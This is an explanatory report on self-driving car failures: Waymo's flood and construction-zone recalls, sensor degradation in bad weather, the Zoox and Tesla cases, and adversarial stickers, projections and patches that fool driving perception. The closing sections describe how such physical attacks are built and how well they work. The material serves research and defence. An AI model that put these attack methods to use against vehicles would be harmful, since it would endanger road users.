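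Waymo did not explain why the software slowed the car. Slowing is often a reasonable compromise when the system is uncertain about a solid object, because a slower impact does much less damage. It helps much less in a flood, because driving into deep water is dangerous even at low speed.

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. This first remedy did not change the driving software's response. NHTSA's letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), stated that the final remedy was still under development.

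Later that month, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributed this to extreme weather and to the cars driving into flooded areas. If any of those cars entered the water after April 20, the restrictions had not covered every road that flooded.

### Driving into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered a freeway construction zone. Five more cars did so on April 19. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the events the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of closures and response to them.

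All six cars had entered planned construction zones, which Waymo could in principle have marked on its map beforehand. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off lanes with active construction. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported that none of the 13 events caused a collision or an injury.

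Waymo's June 17 recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo said the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

A self-driving car can fail to recognize a closed lane because the lane's surface may still be drivable. Freeway cones can stand many metres apart, so an occupancy grid shows a few small obstacles with wide gaps between them. The software has to treat the row of cones as a barrier even though a car would fit between them.

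The other cause can operate even when the software recognizes the closure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staying in a crowded lane carries a 5% chance of a crash with a harm of 300, for an average harm of 15. If the planner assigns a fixed penalty of 10 to entering a closed lane, it will choose the closed lane. An empty lane can therefore be rated as safer when the software undervalues the risk to workers. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge. That fits a car reacting to the traffic around it, although a passenger can't know what the software had detected.

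### The June remedy

Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and by June 29 had updated every car capable of driverless operation. It started to resume freeway driving on June 25. In an amended filing on July 2, Waymo told NHTSA that the software recognized freeway construction zones better, prioritized them more appropriately over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one.

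Slowing down, the last of these changes, is the most general because it limits the harm if the car has already entered a construction zone by mistake. Better recognition helps mainly with closures that resemble the ones engineers worked on. But the car still has to detect that it may be in a construction zone before it slows down.

The update also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, under the same condition. Outside the driving software, Waymo changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones and let remote staff give more help to cars that enter them.

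### More closures and the California ban

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from Waymo's next recall filing that eight more closed-lane events happened between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. The first eight probably include the three cars that entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5.

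The next day, a Waymo car came upon a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars slow all the lanes behind them, so the closure moves along the freeway and may have no cones or signs. The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past. According to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, a video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. The June improvement for emergency vehicles would have applied only if the software detected a possible construction zone.

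On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered active work zones (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The DMV said this had continued despite corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The department had updated its rules in April, and a California State Assembly hearing paper (2026) lists new enforcement tools among the main changes.

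Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service everywhere. On November 19 it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The only remedy so far is to keep the vehicles off freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports Waymo as saying that, in unusual circumstances, a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. The company said it knew of no collisions or injuries from these events.

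A separate recall filed the same day did involve a collision. A Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The software apparently failed to treat the officer's last signal as still in force. Waymo had finished updating the cars on November 6.

### Fixing one group of cases at a time

There were 13 events over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn. These counts don't suggest that the June remedy solved the problem, but they don't show that it failed completely either. Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove in each period, and it restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. The reports also mention no closed-lane events in the 14 weeks between the return to freeways and October 1.

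The spring cases were also a narrower sample than their number suggests. The Good–Turing estimate, a formula from statistics, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

P(new) ≈ n₁ / n

where n₁ is the number of kinds observed exactly once and n the total number of observations. If each car counts as one observation, there were six cases of missed ramp signs and seven of driving between cones. No kind occurred only once, so the estimate is zero. But cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at similar closures, so it makes more sense to count days. There were three, two with missed ramp signs and one with cones, and the estimate rises to one in three. Three observations are far too few for a precise figure, but they do show why an engineer shouldn't expect the list to be complete. The traffic break in November was a new kind.

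Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* after the June recall that Waymo had made the same mistake with floods, school buses and construction zones. Each time, it kept operating after a quick fix, and more incidents followed. Koopman thinks Waymo should have investigated and considered suspending operations after the first Phoenix event on April 11. If it had taken its Phoenix cars off the freeway then, the five events on April 19 would not have happened.

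Koopman's "quick fixes" were mostly temporary measures, such as avoiding known construction zones. The autumn events are a harder test because they followed a full software remedy, which Waymo had developed after looking for the root causes. Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how its cars would stop for a bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software, but NHTSA opened a new inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles in November 2026. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

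Koopman also asks whether the move to end-to-end learning makes the fixes hard to get right. This is plausible, because engineers can add a written rule that covers every row of cones, whereas a network trained on more examples of cones may still fail on a layout it hasn't encountered. But written rules have gaps too, and Waymo has not disclosed enough about the causes to settle the question.

Fixing known cases is still worthwhile because the same closure layouts recur on many roads. But the end of one group of incidents does not show that the cars can handle closures in general.

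### What a narrower domain achieves and costs

Restricting the operational design domain works best when the car can reliably determine whether it is inside the limits. Freeways are easy to exclude because their locations are fixed and mapped. A freeway ban keeps driverless Waymo cars away from road workers there even if the software still can't recognize cones. Floods and construction zones come and go, so avoiding them depends on forecasts, closure lists and the car's own perception.

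A reliable rule also excludes much safe driving. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had freeway service: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A 12-mile trip takes about 11 minutes at 65 mph and 29 minutes at an average of 25 mph. The slower route also takes the car past more intersections, cyclists and pedestrians, so some of the risk moves to other streets. Crashes there usually happen at lower speeds, and whether the total risk rises or falls depends on crash rates for the two kinds of road.

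TNW is harsher, concluding that a service unable to reliably detect cones and closure signs was not ready for freeways. Construction is routine on freeways, so a developer could have expected these cases before launch, even if it couldn't predict every layout.

A restriction that keeps driverless cars off the freeway also cuts the number of incursions to zero regardless of the software's quality, so the count no longer indicates whether the software has improved. Waymo is still testing on the freeway with trained specialists behind the wheel, which lets it keep collecting examples of closures while a human can intervene. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban, and it has set no date for a decision.

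## Bad weather, smoke, glare and failing sensors

Flooded and closed roads are hard to recognize even when every sensor works well, but fog, smoke, glare and dirt degrade the sensor data itself. Their effect varies by sensor. For example, fog that hides a car from lidar barely weakens the car's radar echo.

### Fog, rain and snow in front of a lidar

The power that a lidar receives from an object at distance R is roughly proportional to

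exp(−2αR) / R²

The R² accounts for the light spreading out on its way back. The coefficient α measures how strongly each metre of air scatters or absorbs light, and the 2 is there because the pulse crosses the fog twice. Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which contrast drops to 5%, so α is about 3 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 100 metres, α is 0.03 per metre, so an object 50 metres away returns exp(−3), or about 5%, of its clear-air signal.

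The table is based on a lidar that can detect a certain dark object at up to 200 metres in clear air. The car brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a one-second delay, as in the debris examples.

| Visibility | Signal from 50 m, compared with clear air | Longest detection distance | Highest speed from which the car can stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 37% | 85 m | 59 mph |
| 150 m | 14% | 60 m | 48 mph |
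| 100 m | 5% | 48 m | 42 mph |
| 50 m | 0.2% | 31 m | 32 mph |

A stronger laser helps surprisingly little. At 100 metres' visibility, doubling its power extends the detection distance only from 48 to 55 metres.

Fog droplets also reflect the laser light. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of corrupted lidar data, simulates this by calculating, for each laser point, the weakened echo from the object and the strongest echo from the fog. If the fog's echo is stronger, the simulation moves the point from the object to a false position in the air. Many lidars can record several echoes per pulse, so the software may still recover the object if its echo stands out from the sensor's noise.

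Snowflakes are larger and farther apart than fog droplets, so they block some beams completely and let others through. In rain, much of the trouble comes from the wet road, which returns less light to the sensor. Points on the road disappear when their echoes drop below the sensor's noise level.

### Glare, darkness and water on the lens

Light from an object crosses the fog only once on its way to a camera, so an object 50 metres away in the same fog keeps 22% of its contrast.

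Low sun can reduce contrast just as much in clear air. Suppose a pedestrian has a brightness of 60 against a background of 100, a contrast of 40%. If sunlight scattering off a dusty windscreen adds 900 to every pixel, the values become 960 and 1,000, and the contrast falls to 4%. Pixels that reach the sensor's maximum value hold no detail. A shorter exposure prevents that but darkens the shadows, where the pedestrian may be.

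At night the camera collects too little light. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N. That noise is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100 photons. A longer exposure collects more photons but smears anything that moves.

A small drop of water on the lens can affect a large part of the view. A drop 3 millimetres wide on a cover 1 centimetre in front of the lens spans about 17 degrees, which is 15 metres of road at a distance of 50 metres. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI models answer questions about videos, gives some idea of how lens obstructions compare with bad weather and darkness. Snow reduced the accuracy of its 23 models by an average of 9.5 percentage points, rain by 8.9, fog by 8.7 and night by 6.4. But "glass occlusion", a simulated obstruction in front of the camera, caused the largest drop for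 every model, and poor focus caused the second largest for 22 of them.

### What radar adds, and its ghosts

Car radars use waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so fog scatters them very little. In fog with 100 metres' visibility, a radar echo from 50 metres away loses a few per cent of its power at most, while a lidar echo from the same distance loses 95%. Raindrops are closer in size to the waves, so they weaken radar more. In heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour, a radar echo from 100 metres away loses roughly 40% of its power, and a film of water or ice on the radar's cover can weaken it further.

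Radar can also detect ghost objects, because metal surfaces reflect its waves like mirrors. Suppose a self-driving car is 40 metres behind another car, and a steel barrier runs 3 metres to the left of both. Waves that bounce off the barrier on the way out and back make a second car appear 6 metres to the left of the real one. Waves can also make the round trip between the two vehicles twice, which creates a ghost at double the distance and double the closing speed. Software can discard the ghost behind the barrier by checking the map, but a ghost in an open lane is harder to rule out.

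Real metal objects cause false alarms too. From 100 metres away, an overhead sign 5 metres above the road is only 3 degrees above the horizontal, and a radar with poor vertical resolution may register it as an object on the road. Designers have often dealt with this by programming the system to ignore echoes from stationary objects, but it can then miss a stopped car.

A system that combines cameras and radar doesn't necessarily resist fog as well as radar does. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five fusion networks with eight kinds of disturbance to camera images and three to radar data. Moderate camera disturbances severely worsened detection and distance estimates, even though the radar data were intact. The networks evidently depended much more on the camera than on the radar.

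### Faults in the sensors themselves

Dust and insects can stick to a lidar's window and block some of its beams until someone cleans it. A beam can also fail electronically. On the 128-beam lidar from the debris benchmarks, one dead beam widens the gap between neighbouring rows of laser points at 50 metres from 31 to 61 centimetres. A black car also returns few laser points, even when the lidar has no fault. Pulses from other cars' lidars can add false points, which engineers call crosstalk, and an attacker can create false echoes on purpose.

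Other faults affect timing and alignment:

- A camera may drop frames, or freeze and send the same image again. At 65 mph the car travels 2.9 metres in a tenth of a second.
- If a camera's clock is 50 milliseconds behind the lidar's while the car turns at 30 degrees per second, the two sensors disagree by 1.5 degrees. That is 1.3 metres at a distance of 50 metres.
- A knock or a temperature change can tilt a sensor. With the stereo camera from the Lost and Found experiment, a one-degree tilt shifts the image by 40 pixels. A pedestrian 50 metres away is only about 23 pixels wide, so all the pedestrian's laser points would land on the background.

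### What each corruption costs in accuracy

Researchers measure these effects by adding simulated weather or faults to clean recordings at several levels of severity. Many use nuScenes, a set of drives in Boston and Singapore recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar.

In *MultiCorrupt*, Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested five detectors that combine camera and lidar data. The table shows what share of its clean-data score each detector kept, averaged over three steps. The score combines average precision with errors in properties such as position and speed.

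| Corruption | Three steps | Share of score kept, worst to best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Too much light | Rising brightness | 94–99% |
| Darkness | Rising noise | 93–99% |
| Missing camera frames | 20%, 40%, 60% | 84–99% |
| Missing laser points | 70%, 80%, 90% | 85–93% |
| Motion blur | Rising jitter | 83–87% |
| Snow | 5, 35, 70 mm per hour | 75–83% |
| Frozen frames | 20%, 40%, 60% | 74–79% |
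| Shifted calibration | 1°, 2°, 3° in 20%, 40%, 60% of the data | 69–81% |
| Fog | Visibility of 300, 150, 50 m | 58–81% |
| Fewer lidar beams | 16, 8, 4 | 63–79% |

Shifted calibration hurt all five detectors more than snow did. The detector that kept only 58% in fog mixes camera and lidar data at an early stage, and the researchers think this lets noise from either sensor affect the whole result. The two most robust detectors process the data from each sensor more independently.

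A newer test separates the sensors' contributions. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) applied five levels of simulated weather based on the 2023 benchmark nuScenes-C. The table shows the mean average precision over all object classes (mAP) for three existing detectors.

| Condition | DETR3D (cameras) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFusion-MIT (both) |
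|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 |
| Night, level 5 | 2.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| Sunlight, level 5 | 18.7 | 54.3 | 56.3 |
| Fog, level 5 | 17.1 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rain, level 5 | 14.9 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Snow, level 3 | 3.1 | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| Snow, level 5 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

At night the combined detector loses less than 5 points because darkness doesn't change the lidar data. Snow degrades both sensors, and by level 3 the combined detector is no better than lidar alone.

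Absolute scores depend heavily on how researchers simulate the weather. In this test, BEVFusion-MIT averaged 28.8 mAP across the five levels of snow. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) cites a published nuScenes-C result of 62.8 for the same design, although the clean scores differ by less than 2 points. The levels are also unevenly spaced. In *RESBev* (2026), the second level of darkness multiplies image brightness by 0.325 and the third by 0.3, so they are almost the same.

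The choice of network matters as much. On KITTI-C, a similar benchmark built on recordings from Germany, simulated snow cut one network's average precision for cars from 85.9 to 34.6, while RoboFusion-L's fell only from 88.0 to 85.3. So the snowy data still contained most of the information needed to find the cars, but the weaker network failed to use it. *MambaFusion* (2026), tested on nuScenes-C, reports an average loss of 8.55% across 20 corruptions, nearly the same as RoboFusion-L, but scores 1.9 points lower than RoboFusion-L in snow.

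Higher accuracy on clean data does not guarantee robustness. Kong and colleagues tested 34 lidar networks and found that several recent ones beat the baseline on clean scans but fell below it on corrupted ones. They then fine-tuned a network to give the same output for a scan with 60% of its points missing as for the full scan, and varied the size of the cells into which it divides space. The share of its clean-scan accuracy that it kept on corrupted scans rose from 84.7% to 89.7%, while its accuracy on clean scans fell by about one point.

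These tests use recordings, so they measure detections but not crashes. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) points out that offline lidar benchmarks miss effects that develop as a car drives.

### Why a silent fault can be worse than a dead sensor

A simple timer can detect within a fraction of a second that a lidar has stopped sending data. But a lidar with grime over part of its window keeps sending scans on time and in the right format. If the software treats missing echoes as free space, it will mistake a pedestrian behind the grime for empty road. Thai and colleagues call such data "corrupted-but-present".

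The MoME detector was trained to cope with sensor failures by choosing between camera data, lidar data and a combination of the two. It scored 71.2 mAP on clean data and 42.4 with the lidar data removed entirely. With simulated lidar crosstalk at the second of five levels, it scored 10.8, about a quarter of its score with no lidar data.

BEVFusion-MIT lost only about one point to crosstalk, but it scored 0.0 in Zhang and colleagues' test when they removed the lidar, although all six cameras still worked. So an outright failure is safer only if the software has a working alternative and switches to it. A camera-only detector that the team trained scored 32.6, so switching to it would recover about half the normal accuracy.

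A test of a partly blocked lidar shows why the car also needs to detect partial faults. When the lidar covered only 120 degrees, BEVFusion-MIT scored 20.2, worse than the 32.6 from cameras alone.

*Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, reports more encouraging results for combining sensors. BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, loses less than 10% of its accuracy under various corruptions, while a camera-only network drops to 3.3% mAP when the images are noisy. Both findings can be true because image noise doesn't affect the lidar data.

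### Self-checks and repairs

A car can measure fog by solving the lidar formula for α. If the map shows a road sign 50 metres away and its echo has 5% of the usual strength, α is −ln(0.05)/100, or 0.03 per metre. Weak echoes from signs in every direction suggest fog, while weak echoes in only one direction suggest dirt on the window. The check needs mapped landmarks within range, and a dirty or missing sign would give a false reading.

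Even crude checks can help set how much a network relies on lidar. Zhang and colleagues' system, Grace-BEV, has one image-processing branch that uses lidar data and one that doesn't. Mixing them equally gave an average of 35.5 mAP (mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy) over five kinds of sensor failure. Setting the mix by the number of laser points raised the average to 44.6, and a learned rule raised it to 48.9.

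But the learned mix does not measure sensor health, since the lidar-guided branch still got about half the weight with the lidar completely gone. The same mix also applies to the whole scene, although dirt usually covers only part of the view. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) identifies the same limitation in other robust driving networks, which mostly assess a whole sensor or scene at once.

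Thai and colleagues instead add small correction modules to an existing network and train only those. On KITTI-C, the modules raised the weaker network's precision from 34.6 to 54.7 in snow and from 45.1 to 60.3 in fog, with almost no change on clean data. MoME's precision under crosstalk rose only from 10.8 to 16.3. Corrections like these also don't give the planner a measure of visibility, so the car needs a separate estimate of sensor health, or it might keep driving too fast when visibility is poor.

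Camera health is difficult to estimate. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset of deliberately corrupted driving video, includes a baseline model that estimates it, but the model responds only weakly to sensor noise, image compression and poor focus. Poor focus was also the second most harmful fault in GRAPE-Bench. The two tests used different videos, but together they suggest that an image can pass a health check and still cause many errors.

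### Cleaning, slowing down and stopping

Wipers, water jets, compressed air and heaters can remove dirt, rain or ice from a sensor, but they can't clear the air in front of it. A second camera with an overlapping view also protects against dirt on the first, but fog will impair both, so the car needs a different kind of sensor, such as radar.

A car has to slow down early in fog. At 65 mph it needs 99 metres to stop, but when visibility is 100 metres, the lidar in the earlier table detects the dark object only from 48 metres. The car can stop within that distance if it has already slowed to 42 mph. When even low speed is unsafe, the car should reach a minimal risk condition, preferably off the road, because the drivers behind can't see well in fog either. It needs working sensors to find a place to stop, so if it waits until the last one fails, it can no longer make a controlled stop.

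### The Zoox smoke recall

Smoke can leave a car much less time to slow down than fog usually does, because a thick cloud of smoke can have a sharp edge. On June 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the vehicle drove in, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and first responders then put out cones that blocked two of the three lanes. Zoox reported no injuries.

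On July 8 Zoox recalled the software on all 105 vehicles that had used it on public roads since April 23. It said the software might fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. Zoox planned to update the software to improve the vehicles' existing smoke detection. Meanwhile, it strengthened its measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires.

The filing's section on the cause is blank. The software may have treated the smoke as harmless. Developers have good reason to filter out exhaust steam, since cars would otherwise brake for it on cold mornings. But the same filter could also remove smoke, which warns of a fire behind it. The hard braking suggests that the car recognized a hazard only after entering the scene.

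Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records. That is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because Zoox did not say how often its vehicles had encountered heavy smoke and handled it correctly.

### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in October 2024, after four crashes. The alleged defect is that the software fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its cameras, and so fails to warn the driver properly. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured.

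In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until just before impact. Tesla's records included further crashes in similar conditions. In each, the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA thinks the count may be too low because of limits in how Tesla labelled its data.

Tesla began developing an update to its detection of degraded cameras on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said that a "direct photon-counting" method eliminates degradation from glare. Working with raw sensor counts could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it can't restore detail in a pixel that has reached its maximum or recover light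 that fog has scattered away.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it may seek a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the case now covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on July 2, asks Tesla for its detection distances in fog, smoke and glare, and for the time between detecting poor visibility and alerting the driver. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA also asks about changes meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the software to miss more real hazards.

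NHTSA also wants all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. Radar is good at detecting a vehicle ahead through fog or glare, so it might have helped in some of these crashes, but only if the software had given its data enough weight. The agency has not said that removing radar caused the crashes.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12. By early December 2026, there were no reports that NHTSA had closed the case or that Tesla had issued a recall over it.

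## Signs, patches and images made to fool cameras

A specially designed pattern can make a car's software misread a camera image even when the image is sharp and well lit. Researchers have done this with stickers on signs, patches on the road, patterned car bodies, projected pictures and written words. Most of their experiments measure whether a model mislabels an image, and fewer test whether the car then drives wrongly.

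### Why small changes can have large effects

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. Let x be an image, y its correct label, f the model and L a measure of the model's error. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The limit ε keeps the change too small for people to notice.

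Such a change can work because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of a million pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights average 0.001 in size and the attacker moves every pixel value by 0.01 in whichever direction pushes the total toward the wrong answer, the total shifts by 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, shifting it by only about 0.01. Neural networks are more complicated, but the same reasoning explains why random noise rarely fools them and a calculated pattern can.

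In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can use them to calculate which way to change each pixel to mislead the model. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters, so they usually design the pattern on a publicly available model, hoping it will also fool the target.

### Patterns that work on the road

Changing pixels directly requires access to the car's data, so an attacker on the street has to change physical objects instead. The camera will record the object from many distances and angles, in changing light. The attacker therefore looks for a printed pattern p that works on average:

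maximise E[L(f(A(x, p, t)), y)] − λR(p)

Here t is one combination of distance, angle, lighting and blur, and A(x, p, t) is the scene with the pattern in it under those conditions. E is the average over all combinations. The penalty R(p), weighted by λ, discourages colours that printers can't reproduce and detail too fine for a camera to record.

In the best-known example, from 2018, researchers used stickers to make academic models misread or miss stop signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader, using altered speed-limit signs. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues, lists a 2018 camouflage for whole vehicles and a 2021 road patch designed to mislead lane detection.

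### How many fooled frames hide a sign

Suppose an altered stop sign fools the detector in 70% of frames, and the tracker confirms a sign after three detections in five frames. Each frame has a 30% chance of a detection, so the probability that one window of five frames confirms the sign is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

If the approach to the sign contains ten such independent windows, the probability that at least one confirms the sign is 1 − (1 − 0.163)¹⁰, or about 83%. An attack that fools 70% of frames would then hide the sign on only about one approach in six. To hide it on nine approaches in ten, an attack would have to fool about 89% of frames.

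As with debris, real frames are not independent, because the view barely changes from one to the next. A pattern that fools 70% of frames can therefore have very different results. If it fools every frame on 70% of approaches and none on the rest, the car misses the sign on 70% of approaches. If it instead fools only the first 70% of frames on every approach, the car always detects the sign, though perhaps too late.

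### Altered signs and production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published methods of hiding signs, including the 2018 stickers, on four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They designed the patterns using two public vision models, put them on stop signs and 25 mph signs, and drove the cars past at 5 mph on a parking structure roof. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the sign on its display at the right time.

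The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and model. They worked in every run for the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between academic models. The 2018 stickers worked in one of their ten combinations.

The team estimates that these results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the estimate counts all sales by five brands but is based on one model from each of four brands.

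One possible reason for the failures is memory. Three of the four cars stored a sign after the team had displayed it for only one second. They kept it for at least a minute after it had disappeared, until they had driven past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the attack works in stretch j with probability fⱼ, then

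chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

chance of creating a ghost sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_m)

If an attack has a 70% success rate in each of five stretches, it has a 17% chance of hiding a sign and a 99.8% chance of creating a ghost sign. Memory therefore makes missed signs less likely but ghost signs more likely.

But memory can't explain every failed attack. The only car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign reader, while two attacks succeeded on a car that had it.

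The team also tested the three methods outdoors in white-box attacks on academic models. The table shows the share of frames in which each method hid a stop sign, and the chance that it would hide the sign for the whole approach, calculated from the formula for speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

| Distance from the sign | 2018 stickers | 2019 method | 2022 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
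| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

The last row may understate the danger. The 2018 stickers hid the sign almost completely beyond 20 metres and mostly failed within 15. The formula counts this as a failed attack because the car detects the sign before passing it. But under the assumptions used for debris, a car travelling at 25 mph needs about 22 metres to stop, so one that first detects a stop sign at 15 metres can't stop in time.

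The tests on production cars also covered only what appeared on the display. They don't show whether a car would have driven through the stop sign, and in all four cars a human driver would still have been responsible for stopping.

### Painted and projected objects

An artist can paint a picture on the road that looks like a solid object from one viewpoint. Shuvo and Hossain (*PHANTOM*, 2025) placed distorted pictures of vehicles on a road in the driving simulator CARLA, and four detectors mistook them for real objects. The errors began when the car was about 10 metres from the picture and occurred in every frame once it was 6 to 9 metres away, depending on the detector. Rain weakened the effect but did not prevent it.

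Shuvo and Hossain argue that this leaves too little time for a safe manoeuvre and forces the car into emergency braking, but they measured only detections and did not measure braking. At 30 mph the car covers 8 metres in 0.6 seconds. If computing and brake delay take half a second, the brakes act for only a tenth of a second before the car reaches the picture. If the software then drops the object, the car hardly slows, but if the tracker keeps it, the car may brake hard in front of other traffic.

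A painting is also flat. Lidar would measure an ordinary road surface there, and so should the stereo method tested on lost cargo.

A projector can create a similar false image, and the attacker can switch it off afterwards. Shuvo and Hossain note that an earlier projector attack worked only at night. Projecting a false speed limit for one second may be enough to affect a car that stores signs, if its software accepts the sign as real.

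### Camouflaged cars

Many driving systems combine images from several cameras into a single overhead map of features and use it to detect objects. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a pattern for a whole car body that disturbs this map at the car's location. They printed the pattern, stuck it on a full-size Audi and photographed the car with six cameras from various distances and directions.

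The pattern hid an average of 51% of the cars that three models had detected in normal paint, even though it was not designed for those models. The strongest earlier camouflage hid 36%. A detection counted only if the reported box overlapped enough with the real car, so some of the "hidden" cars may have been detected with a misplaced box, and a planner might still brake for them.

The effect also varied greatly with distance. In simulation, the detector's average precision for the camouflaged car, seen from one direction, was 0.001 at 40 metres, 0.404 at 25 metres and 0.641 at 15 metres, then fell to 0.123 at 10 metres. For a normally painted car, it was 0.618 overall. A car approaching from 40 metres would probably detect the camouflaged car at some point, but possibly too late to stop. Lyu and colleagues tested only perception, not how often a collision would follow.

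### Patches that stop a car but don't steer it

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured driving directly. They ran three unmodified driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, in a closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions change what its cameras record next. The programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, use cameras but no lidar. The researchers designed their patches with full knowledge of each program's neural network, but without using the rest of the program.

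A patch on a straight road stopped all three cars, so none finished its route. TCP did not stop for a patch of random noise or for one designed without allowing for differences in colour and lighting.

The team then designed patches to push the car into the oncoming lane or make it miss a right turn. With TCP and NEAT, the patches changed the direction the network chose, but the cars still followed the road. Both programs have a rule that replaces the network's direction with that of the next GPS point on the route if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched off TCP's rule, the patch made the car leave its lane. NEAT made the turn even without its rule, probably because of the controller that converts the planned path into steering commands.

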